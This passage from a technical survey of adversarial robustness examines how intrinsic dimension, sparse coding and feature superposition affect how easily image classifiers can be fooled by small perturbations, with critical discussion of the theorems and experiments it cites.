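| Participation ratio, per class | Salvatore and colleagues | about 10 | – |
| Two nearest neighbours, per class | Salvatore and colleagues | about 20 | – |
| Two nearest neighbours | Haldar and colleagues | 32 | 15 |
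| Two nearest neighbours | Pope and colleagues | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum likelihood, $k$ = 3 to 20 | Pope and colleagues | 13–26 | 7–13 |
| Maximum likelihood, corrected for curvature and density | Pope and colleagues | 96 | 25 |
| Distances along a neighbour graph | Pope and colleagues | 7 | 7 |
| Local principal components | Haldar and colleagues | 9 | 38 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because some count linear components and others count local degrees of freedom. That can't explain why the same two-neighbour method gave 11 in one paper and 32 in another. Even the ranking of the datasets by dimension is uncertain, because two rows of the table give MNIST more dimensions than CIFAR-10.

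Nearest-neighbour estimates also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. The formulas assume that the neighbours are close enough for the set to look flat and evenly filled. In $d$ dimensions, halving the typical distance to a neighbour takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a million times as many for $d = 20$. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so even the nearest neighbours are far away, and a ball large enough to reach them extends past the edge of the data. The number of points in a ball of radius $r$ then grows more slowly than $r^d$, which lowers the estimate.

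Pope and colleagues measured this bias with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into an image. Fixing some of these numbers limits the dimension of the images to at most the number left free. With 10,000 images and $k = 5$, the estimates were 9.3 for 8 free numbers, 23.5 for 32, 28.7 for 64 and 28.5 for 128, so the method did not distinguish the last two cases. They also added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, and the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) tested nearest-neighbour methods on 2,000 points from a curved 128-dimensional set, and the estimates from the two methods described above were off by about 80.

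Salvatore and colleagues find that natural images have low dimension, and they consider their samples large enough to support this. But a high-dimensional set also gives a low estimate when there are too few points, so the figure of 20 is safer as a lower bound.

### Near the set, not on it

All these methods also depend on scale, because real images don't lie exactly on a thin surface. Rounding to 256 grey levels is enough to move them off one. The rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.0011 per value, giving a total length of 0.063 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.44 for a 224 by 224 photograph. The DeepFool perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's length, or about 0.37 for a mid-grey image of that size. Rounding can therefore move a photograph further than a minimal attack does, but in a haphazard direction that rarely changes the classifier's decision.

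The distance to a linear subspace is much larger. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image lies about 13.9 from the average image. If 216 components hold 95% of the variance, a typical image lies about $13.9 \times \sqrt{0.05} \approx 3.1$ from the subspace they span, which is about six times the usual $\ell_2$ attack budget of 0.5.

Yeats and colleagues give a formula for what such thickness does to an estimate. Their method adds noise of size $\sigma$ to an image and asks a trained network to remove it. Noise across a thin surface is removable, but noise along it looks like ordinary variation and stays, so the leftover error counts the dimensions. If the data have a thickness $\hat\sigma$ around a $d$-dimensional surface, the expected count is at least

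$$d + (n-d)\,\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2}.$$

For $d = 20$ and $n = 3{,}072$, the count rises from 20 to 50 when the thickness is one tenth of the added noise, and to 1,546 when the two are equal.

The dimension may also differ between images. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, model the data as a union of manifolds with different dimensions, so that a handwritten 8 can have more ways to vary than a 1. Their dimension estimates for natural images changed with the network's architecture but still tracked how well each image compresses. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, dispute the manifold picture itself. They trained a network to assign probabilities to 64 by 64 ImageNet images and examined how the probability changes around each one. Some images had full-dimensional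 neighbourhoods of appreciable size, so a small enough perturbation of these images cannot be off-manifold. Others had lower-dimensional neighbourhoods even at scales finer than one grey level.

If a theorem assumes that the data lie exactly in a low-dimensional set, the data have zero variance outside it, and the proof may depend on that. For example, if the data vary even slightly outside the set, an extreme tilt of the decision boundary lowers accuracy somewhat. The result of Melamed and colleagues requires the data to have no component outside the subspace, because otherwise training would change the weights in those directions. Such results apply to real images only if small variances have almost the same effect as zero variance, which needs separate evidence.

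### Does higher-dimensional data make classifiers more fragile?

Most experiments vary the ambient dimension but not the intrinsic dimension. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The maximum-likelihood estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23 while the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, and the networks became easier to fool with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of a given size. Framing MNIST digits with grey pixels, which add inputs but no information, also reduced robustness. Haldar and colleagues attribute these losses of robustness to the gap between the two dimensions. The resolution result may have a simpler explanation, though, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived a similar trend for untrained networks without assuming anything about intrinsic dimension.

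This trend doesn't follow from the data alone. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers MNIST digits enlarged by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block. Copying doubles every Euclidean distance between digits, so the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier also doubles. Ordinary training nevertheless produced less robust classifiers on the larger digits. Pope and colleagues found that networks needed more training images to classify unperturbed images accurately when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but that image size hardly mattered.

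Haldar and colleagues varied the intrinsic dimension $d$ in a simulation with 2,000 inputs, and networks became more robust as it rose. But raising the dimension also moved the classes apart. The typical distance between cluster centres grew like $\sqrt{d}$ while the spread around each centre stayed about the same, so quadrupling the dimension doubled the separation. That separation alone could account for the result, so the simulation is not clear evidence against the idea that higher-dimensional data are more fragile.

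A theoretical argument about similarity search, in which a system ranks stored items by their distance from a query, points in the opposite direction. If the number of items within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, the hundredth-nearest item is about 2.5 times as far away as the nearest for $d = 5$, but only 1.26 times for $d = 20$. A relatively small move can therefore reorder the results when $d$ is large. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) derives the exact distribution of the relative perturbation required, which shrinks on average as the local dimension rises. The result doesn't cover the boundaries that a trained network learns.

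Evidence from real images more directly supports a role for the separation between classes. Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared six networks on eleven datasets, seven of them medical scans, in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They defined label sharpness as the inverse of the smallest distance between two sampled images with different labels. A fast gradient sign attack tended to raise the loss more on datasets with sharper labels, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.77 depending on the network and the size of the attack. Medical datasets had sharper labels and were typically more vulnerable, although their intrinsic dimensions overlapped with those of the natural image datasets. Eleven datasets can't establish a cause, and Konz and Mazurowski don't rule out other differences between scans and photographs.

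A classifier's robustness to adversarial examples depends on more than the intrinsic dimension of the images. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks, most of them CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The CIFAR-10 classifiers are all tested on the same images, so the dimension of those images can't explain the differences in their robustness. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the differences to the dimension of the set of inputs that each network confidently assigns to a class, which is a property of the network.

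## How does the sparsity of a signal limit the harm a perturbation can do?

If a classifier has an exact description of how its images are built, it can discard whatever part of a perturbation doesn't fit. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, calculated how much protection this gives when images follow the sparse model $x = D\alpha$, where the image's code $\alpha$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Every atom in the dictionary $D$ has length 1, and the classifier is given $D$. It recovers the code from the image and then computes a linear score, $g = w \cdot \alpha + b$, whose sign decides between two classes. The decision boundary is therefore flat in the space of codes, though usually not in the space of images.

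The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, so the classifier receives $y = x + \delta$. The classifier then picks a code $\hat\alpha$ with the fewest non-zero entries among all codes whose image lies within $\varepsilon$ of $y$. Because this search uses $\varepsilon$, the designer has to know it in advance.

### The stability theorem

The image $D\alpha$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the perturbed image $y$ because the attacker can move it no further than that. The image $D\hat\alpha$ also lies within $\varepsilon$ of $y$, because the classifier chooses only among codes that meet this condition. The two images are therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The classifier picks the sparsest of these codes, and the true code $\alpha$ is one of them, so the recovered code $\hat\alpha$ has no more non-zero entries than $\alpha$. Each code has at most $k$ non-zero entries,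 so their difference $\hat\alpha - \alpha$ has at most $2k$.

Two codes can still be far apart when their images are close. If two atoms are nearly identical, swapping one for the other changes the code a lot and the image hardly at all. The restricted isometry constant $\eta_s$ measures this danger. It is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\eta_s)\|v\|_2^2 \le \|Dv\|_2^2 \le (1+\eta_s)\|v\|_2^2$$

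holds for every $v$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. When $\eta_s$ is close to 0, the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of such vectors. Taking $s = 2k$ and $v = \hat\alpha - \alpha$ gives

$$(1-\eta_{2k})\|\hat\alpha-\alpha\|_2^2 \le 4\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\hat\alpha-\alpha\|_2 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\eta_{2k}}}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score changes by at most $\|w\|_2$ times this amount. If $M$ is the smallest margin of any image in the data, every decision survives as long as

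$$M > \frac{2\|w\|_2\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\eta_{2k}}}.$$

Like the Lipschitz bound, this guarantee is a margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink. With more than two classes, the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors replaces $\|w\|_2$. Adding classes can only increase that distance. Romano and colleagues connect this with the observation that classifiers with many classes are easier to fool.

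### The coherence version

Computing $\eta_{2k}$ for a given dictionary is generally intractable, so Romano and colleagues also state the theorem in terms of the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between two atoms. The step from one to the other needs the inequality

$$\eta_{2k} \le (2k-1)\,\mu.$$

This holds because $\|Dv\|_2^2$ equals $\|v\|_2^2$ plus a cross term for each ordered pair of different atoms. The cross terms add up to at most $\mu$ times the sum of $|v_i||v_j|$ over those pairs. When $v$ has $2k$ non-zero entries, that sum is at most $(2k-1)\|v\|_2^2$.

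The paper's appendix prints this inequality backwards. A dictionary in which only one pair of atoms overlaps, by 0.05, is a counterexample to the printed version, because $\eta_{20}$ is 0.05 while $(20-1)\mu$ is 0.95. This looks like a misprint, and the theorem stands because its proof needs an upper limit on $\eta_{2k}$. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) gives the correct direction.

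Substituting the inequality into the theorem shows that the decision is safe if the number of non-zero entries is below

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\left[1-\left(\frac{2\|w\|_2\,\varepsilon}{M}\right)^2\right]\right).$$

Take a margin of 1, a weight vector of length 1 and a coherence of 0.05. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 10.1, so images built from up to 10 atoms are safe. For $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it falls to 4.1, and only images with up to 4 atoms are safe. Solving for $\varepsilon$ instead gives the energy that each level of sparsity can withstand:

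| Atoms in the image | Guaranteed safe energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 11 or more | none |

In this formula, sparsity matters only because atoms overlap. If all the atoms are at right angles to each other, $\mu$ is zero and the safe energy is $M/(2\|w\|_2)$ however many atoms the image uses.

The theorem understates what sparsity can do, because its proof multiplies the error by the length of the whole weight vector, although at most $2k$ entries of the code can be wrong. In the earlier example of a row of 100 pixels with one white pixel, suppose that the class depends on which half the white pixel is in. A linear classifier with weights of +1 on the left and −1 on the right has a margin of 1 and $\|w\|_2 = 10$. Applied directly to the pixels, it fails once the attacker shifts every pixel by slightly more than 0.01, a perturbation of length about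 0.1, because the many tiny effects add up. A classifier that first finds the sparsest code prevents this by discarding the faint pattern, since the only one-pixel images nearby have their white pixel in the original place. Its decision is safe for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, while the theorem guarantees only 0.05. Counting just the two largest weights would raise the guarantee to 0.35.

### What the bound gives at realistic sizes

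Coherence can't be made arbitrarily small when there are more atoms than dimensions. For $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions, it is at least $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$, which is called the Welch bound. A dictionary of 128 atoms for 8 by 8 patches therefore has a coherence of at least 0.089, so the theorem can cover only patches made from six or fewer atoms, however small the perturbation is. If any two atoms overlap by 0.5, it covers only patches made from a single atom.

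Romano and colleagues work with convolutional dictionaries, in which each atom is a small filter placed somewhere in the image. They count non-zero entries only within each neighbourhood, so a large image can use many atoms. But shifted copies of a filter can overlap heavily. For example, a flat filter eight pixels wide overlaps by 7/8 with a copy shifted one pixel to the side, which again lowers the limit to one atom per neighbourhood. Sulam and colleagues concede that coherence conditions may become too restrictive for convolutional dictionaries.

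### Why a forward pass is layered thresholding

Finding the sparsest code exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries, so a practical classifier has to estimate it. The simplest method computes the inner product of the image with every atom, subtracts a threshold $\beta$ and sets negative results to zero:

$$\hat\alpha = \max(0,\; D^{\top}y - \beta).$$

This is exactly a ReLU layer with weights $D^{\top}$ and bias $-\beta$. Papyan, Romano and Elad had already used this correspondence to analyse convolutional networks. They assume the code is itself sparse in a second dictionary, $\alpha_1 = D_2\alpha_2$, and so on through the layers. An ordinary forward pass then estimates each code in turn by thresholding.

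Thresholding is crude because the inner product with atom $j$ contains more than $\alpha_j$. It also picks up interference from every other active atom that overlaps with $d_j$, and a contribution from the perturbation. To separate active atoms from inactive ones, the smallest true entry must stand out from all of this, which requires

$$k < \frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\,\frac{|\alpha_{\min}|}{|\alpha_{\max}|}\right)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu\,|\alpha_{\max}|},$$

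where $|\alpha_{\min}|$ and $|\alpha_{\max}|$ are the smallest and largest non-zero entries in absolute value. With a coherence of 0.05, entries between 1 and 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 4 atoms. And this only ensures that thresholding finds the right atoms. The remaining error in the entries must also be too small to use up the margin.

Basis pursuit is slower and more accurate. It chooses the code that minimises

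$$\tfrac12\|y-D\alpha\|_2^2+\xi\|\alpha\|_1,$$

where the second term penalises the sum of the absolute entries and drives most of them to zero. A standard algorithm starts with a thresholding step, compares the resulting image with $y$, and uses the difference to correct the code, repeating until the code settles. A network can carry out these repetitions as extra feedback loops with the same weights.

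Suppose two atoms overlap by 0.6 and the image is the first atom alone. Their inner products with the image are 1 and 0.6, so soft-thresholding them at 0.3 gives the code (0.7, 0.3), which wrongly includes the second atom. Basis pursuit with $\xi = 0.3$ gives (0.7, 0). After 0.7 times the first atom is subtracted from the image, the remainder has an inner product of only 0.18 with the second atom, below the 0.3 needed to activate it. If the atoms were at right angles, the two methods would give the same code.

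Romano and colleagues prove that basis pursuit finds no spurious atoms if $k \le \frac13(1+1/\mu)$ and $\xi = 4\varepsilon$. For a coherence of 0.05, the limit is 7 atoms, regardless of the contrast between large and small entries. They describe this condition as less strict than the one for thresholding, which is true when the contrast is substantial. Thresholding allows more atoms if all the entries are equal and the perturbation is tiny.

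### How the error grows with depth

In a deep network, the error in one layer's code becomes the perturbation of the next layer's input. Let $\varepsilon_i$ bound the error after layer $i$, $p_i$ the number of non-zero entries in any one patch of that layer's code, and $k_i$ the number in the wider neighbourhood that affects a patch. For layered thresholding,

$$\varepsilon_i = \sqrt{p_i}\,\big(\varepsilon_{i-1} + (k_i-1)\,\mu_i\,|\alpha_i^{\max}| + \beta_i\big).$$

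The last two terms don't vanish when there is no attack, because interference and the subtracted threshold distort the code of a clean image too. For layered basis pursuit, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_0 \times 7.5^{\,i}\,\sqrt{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_i}.$$

This bound does go to zero with the perturbation, but it grows very quickly with depth. With four non-zero entries per patch, each layer multiplies the bound by 15, so three layers multiply it by 3,375. It then allows an error of up to 34 from a perturbation of 0.01, so the theorem protects a deep classifier only against very small perturbations. Real errors may grow more slowly, because the bound assumes the worst case at every layer.

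The analysis suggests training networks to have low coherence. Romano and colleagues cite Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, as evidence that this works. Parseval training pushes each weight matrix towards a Parseval tight frame, the counterpart of an orthogonal matrix for non-square matrices. It improved robustness, but it reduces the average overlap between atoms, whereas the theorems depend on the largest overlap. The training also keeps the factor by which a layer can stretch a vector close to 1. A smaller stretch factor improves the ordinary Lipschitz bound whether or not the signal is sparse, so the success of Parseval networks doesn't favour the sparse explanation over the simpler Lipschitz one.

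### Experiments with basis pursuit

Romano and colleagues first tested single-layer classifiers on synthetic signals in 100 dimensions. Each code had four non-zero entries between 1 and 2, the weight vector had length 1, and they kept only signals with a margin of at least 1. They attacked the classifiers with the fast gradient sign method. With a dictionary of 40 atoms, which can be almost at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions, thresholding and basis pursuit performed similarly. Both withstood larger perturbations than the theory guaranteed.

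With 150 atoms, basis pursuit was clearly more robust than thresholding, whose guarantee fell to zero. For these settings, the thresholding guarantee is at best $\varepsilon < 0.25 - 7\mu$, which is positive only if the coherence $\mu$ is below 0.036. By the Welch bound, 150 atoms in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.058, so the guarantee could not be positive. The guarantee for basis pursuit is less clear because the paper's formulas disagree. The stated limit on the error of the code, $7.5\varepsilon$, would make the decision safe up to $\varepsilon = 0.13$, but the final formula also divides by the number of non-zero entries and gives 0.033.

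They then trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three layers that used either thresholding or basis pursuit. For the two CIFAR datasets, these layers fed into an ordinary four-layer network. Both versions had the same number of weights, but basis pursuit needed more computation. The basis-pursuit network was more accurate under attack on all three datasets.

These results support the theorem less than they appear to. Each network learned its own dictionaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method used to find the code. Nobody knows the true dictionary of natural images, if there is one, and Romano and colleagues acknowledge that real images may not satisfy the assumption about the margin. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, also relies on a single gradient, which may approximate a layer that repeats a thresholding step many times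 less accurately than it approximates an ordinary layer. The basis-pursuit networks could therefore have done better because the attack was less effective against them.

### Are dense signals more vulnerable?

The theorem's condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If an image has too many non-zero entries, the guarantee no longer applies, but a small perturbation still may not be able to change the decision. For example, Tanay and Griffin describe a linear problem that has no adversarial examples, even though no dictionary of moderate size can sparsely represent the noisy half of its images.

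A classifier can still be fragile on sparse signals if it doesn't use their sparsity. The linear classifier in the white-pixel example fails at a perturbation of 0.1 on images with a single non-zero pixel for this reason. The theorem describes a classifier that would be robust if certain conditions held, and its guarantee can fail when atoms overlap or margins are small, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks are fragile.

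### Certificates for learned dictionaries

Sulam and colleagues considered the assumptions of Romano and colleagues too stringent to satisfy or check on real data, and replaced them with a measurable quantity. Their classifier learns its dictionary $D$ along with its weights and computes the code $\alpha$ by basis pursuit with penalty $\lambda$. At the solution, the inner product of each atom with the residual $x - D\alpha$ has absolute value $\lambda$ if the atom is active and at most $\lambda$ if it is inactive. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ measures how far all but $s$ of the atoms are from becoming active. It equals the $(s+1)$-th smallest difference, across all atoms, between $\lambda$ and the absolute value of the atom's inner product with the residual.

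A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the reconstructed image $D\alpha$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so it changes the residual by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the gap is larger than that, the inactive atoms stay inactive, and the old and new codes use the same $s$ atoms. The code then moves by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$. This is half the numerator of the earlier bound, with an isometry constant for $s$ atoms instead of $2k$. The decision is safe for

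$$\varepsilon \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{M\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c}\right\},$$

where $M$ is now the margin of the particular image and $c$ is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. Replacing $\eta_s$ with $(s-1)\mu$, or with a tighter sum of overlaps, makes the certificate easy to compute.

The gap was positive on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with learned dictionaries. In a synthetic test with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054, PGD perturbations smaller than the certified size changed no labels. The sparse certificate needs no noise and holds with certainty, and on 200 MNIST test digits its certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and takes a vote.

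However, the gap can't exceed $\lambda$, so the certificate can't exceed $\lambda/2$. For the two MNIST models, this limit is 0.10 and 0.15, with images scaled to length 1 or less. A larger $\lambda$ raises the limit but makes the codes less informative. Sulam and colleagues also bound the difference between robust performance on the training data and on new data. The leading term of this bound is about $\sqrt{(n+1)m/N}$ for $n$ pixels, $m$ atoms and $N$ training images, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and 60,000 digits, it is 1.8. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative at that size.

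Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the idea to ordinary ReLU networks. The sparsity is now in the network, where many units output zero for any given image, and the images themselves need not be sparse. A unit whose input sum is −3 and whose weight vector has length 2 will stay at zero unless the layer's input moves by more than 1.5. Within that distance, the unit's weights have no effect, and removing them from the matrix can lower the maximum factor by which the layer stretches a change. Ignoring more units gives a smaller factor that holds only over a shorter distance, so the method searches for the best compromise.

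In typical settings this made the Lipschitz constant two to three times smaller, a modest gain given how loose such constants can be for deep networks. The tests used networks with two hidden layers of 500 units on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. RecurJac, an existing certification method, did best on networks with ordinary training. Both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack improved when training also encouraged each layer's weight vectors to be at right angles to one another. On those networks, the sparse certificate was the best of three on MNIST and among the best on SVHN.

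### Sparse-coding defences under stronger attacks

A simpler defence puts a sparse-coding step in front of an ordinary classifier. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) proposed such a front end. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) represents small patches with a large dictionary, keeps only the largest coefficients and replaces each with +1 or −1. Discarding the small coefficients restricts where the attacker can act, and fixing the size of the rest stops small changes from passing through. The classifier trains only on clean images, and the paper reports robustness on CIFAR-10 to $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. But rounding to ±1 also makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, so the result depends on how well the attacks worked around the rounding.

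Other work builds sparse coding into the network itself. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) treats the weights of all layers as one large dictionary and argues that iterative coding can resist noise that a forward pass would amplify. Adding layers with dense connections lowers the smallest coherence such a dictionary could have, but training still has to find weights that come close to that minimum.

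*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to language models by inserting sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sparse code. Attacks built against the original model succeeded less often against the modified one, and sparser codes disrupted them more. Inserting the autoencoders in late layers was largely ineffective. These transferred attacks give less information about how well the modified model would resist an attacker who targets it directly.

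Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, ran that kind of direct attack on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with sparse coding in place of every convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy ranged from 82% under the mildest of five levels of random noise to 24% under the strongest. Under a PGD attack that used the network's own gradients, with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0.01%. Tuning the sparsity penalty raised it to 0.13%. These results don't contradict the theorems, because that budget allows perturbations of Euclidean length 1.74 and nobody has shown that the network meets the theorems' conditions. They do show that building sparse coding into a network and training it normally gives essentially no protection at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test.

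Adversarial training makes networks robust with or without sparse coding, and sparse coding adds little robustness beyond that. With standard adversarial training, sparse coding raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.1% to 43.7%. Across four other training settings, its effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 1.1.

Hou and colleagues achieved larger gains by changing how the coding step measures the mismatch between image and code. Squared error gives great weight to a few large deviations, which an attacker can exploit, so they combined it with absolute error. With standard adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 52.9%. Both versions penalise dense codes in the same way, so the improvement must come mainly from the new error measure.

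The theorems above concern Euclidean perturbations, and for these the gains from sparse coding mostly disappear at the usual size limit of 0.5. Hou and colleagues added sparse coding to two strong defences from RobustBench, PORT and HAT. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 73.8% to 71.8% for PORT and from 72.9% to 66.8% for HAT. With the mixed error measure, accuracy was 72.2% for PORT and 73.2% for HAT, about the same as without sparse coding.

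## Does packing many features into few dimensions make a network fragile?

In the theorems on sparse coding, atoms overlap because the dictionary holds more of them than the image has dimensions. The same thing can happen inside an ordinary network. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, often describe the activity $h$ of a layer as a sum of features:

$$h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_Nv_N.$$

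A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. A layer represents each feature by a direction $v_i$, and the activation $a_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn superposition during training when their features are sparse, and suggested a link to adversarial examples.

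### Why sparse features can share a dimension

Suppose a network has to store two features in a single unit. It can set $h = a_1 - a_2$, then recover the first feature as $\max(0, h)$ and the second as $\max(0, -h)$. Both values are right when at most one feature is active, but wrong when both are, because the activations partly cancel. If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, exactly one is active on about 198 inputs in 10,000 and both on only one. Storing both features therefore produces less error overall than leaving one out. Without the ReLU, the network would output $-a_2$ for the first feature whenever only the second was active.

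Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$. Each feature was zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When sparsity was low, the network kept the $m$ most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As sparsity rose, it stored more features, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more crowded arrangements.

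### How small overlaps add up

If all the directions have length 1, projecting the layer's activity onto $v_j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is the interference. The overlaps $v_i \cdot v_j$ play the same part here as mutual coherence does in a dictionary.

Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 99 others, which is about the smallest average overlap possible when 100 features share 20 dimensions. An ordinary input that activates two of the others at strength 0.5 causes interference of at most 0.2, which the network can remove with a bias of −0.2 and a ReLU. An attacker can change all 99 by 0.05 each, up or down according to the sign of the overlap. The interference is then 0.99, about as much as the feature itself contributes when fully active, although the perturbation has length 0.5.

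More generally, an attacker who can adjust every feature within a total length $\varepsilon$ can change the value read for feature $j$ by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_i\cdot v_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes the feature's overlap of 1 with itself. Averaged over the features, this sum is at least $N/m$, because the $N \times N$ table of overlaps has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues and they add up to $N$. Without superposition the square root is 1. With 100 features in 20 dimensions it is typically $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ or more.

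Elhage and colleagues tested this with perturbations up to 10% as long as the average input. When features were very sparse, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and gradient attacks stalled, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The formula would explain that pattern, since the squared error an attacker can cause grows like $N/m$. More training data wouldn't help, because superposition is the best solution for the average input even with unlimited data.

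They also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the perturbations were 80% as large as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

### Changing sparsity and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued for the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained the same kind of toy network, with 100 features in 20 hidden units, at 30 levels of sparsity, ranging from every feature always active to each feature active 10% of the time. Their main attack added a little noise to avoid stalled gradients and then took one gradient step, again with 10% of the average input length.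 Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were easier to attack.

This experiment varies superposition only by varying the sparsity of the data, so attacks at different sparsity levels aren't strictly comparable. Gorton and Lewis expect this to bias the results against their conclusion, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through. Their second experiment avoids part of the problem by holding sparsity fixed and adding adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and perturbed inputs. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks whose feature overlaps the paper compares, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

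The number of features per dimension didn't fully determine robustness. Vulnerability dipped at the sparsity where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are easier to exploit than others.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on how sparse the features are. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that at sparsity of 0.7 or less, toy networks dropped most features with or without adversarial training. At 0.98 or more, they represented all of them, because interference added almost nothing to the loss. Only at the tested levels from 0.78 to 0.90 did adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features than normally trained ones. If the features of real networks are extremely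 sparse, these toy results give little reason to expect adversarial training to remove them.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of an image network, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them or set the amount of superposition. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks, each adversarially trained on ImageNet at one of four strengths, including zero. With the same number of non-zero entries allowed in each code, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

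Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as less superposition, since an autoencoder has more to represent when a layer of fixed size holds more features. They say they have no other hypothesis for how robustness could lower the error. But adversarial training might teach a network to ignore faint detail in the image. Its activity could then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activity to a standard mean and spread before fitting the autoencoder. This rules out a simple difference in the size of the activity, but not the possibility that it varies in fewer ways.

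*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a more explicit measure of superposition. It calculates the effective number of features as the exponential of the entropy of the autoencoder's activations, so activity spread equally over eight features counts as eight. It then compares this number with the number of units. This is a sharper test of the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition, but it still relies on the autoencoder to find the right features.

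Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, while PGD-attacked images activated 351. That fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. But images attacked with the fast gradient sign method activated only 128, and an autoencoder trained on clean images may use more features for any input it reconstructs poorly.

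### Predicting the perturbation from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a classification task in which the true label of any perturbed input is known. Each of $k$ classes has its own block of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network uses a matrix $W_e$ to compress all the inputs into an $m$-dimensional vector $h$ and computes the score of each class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the true answer stays the same.

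The perturbation that most increases the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$, for a given Euclidean length, is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

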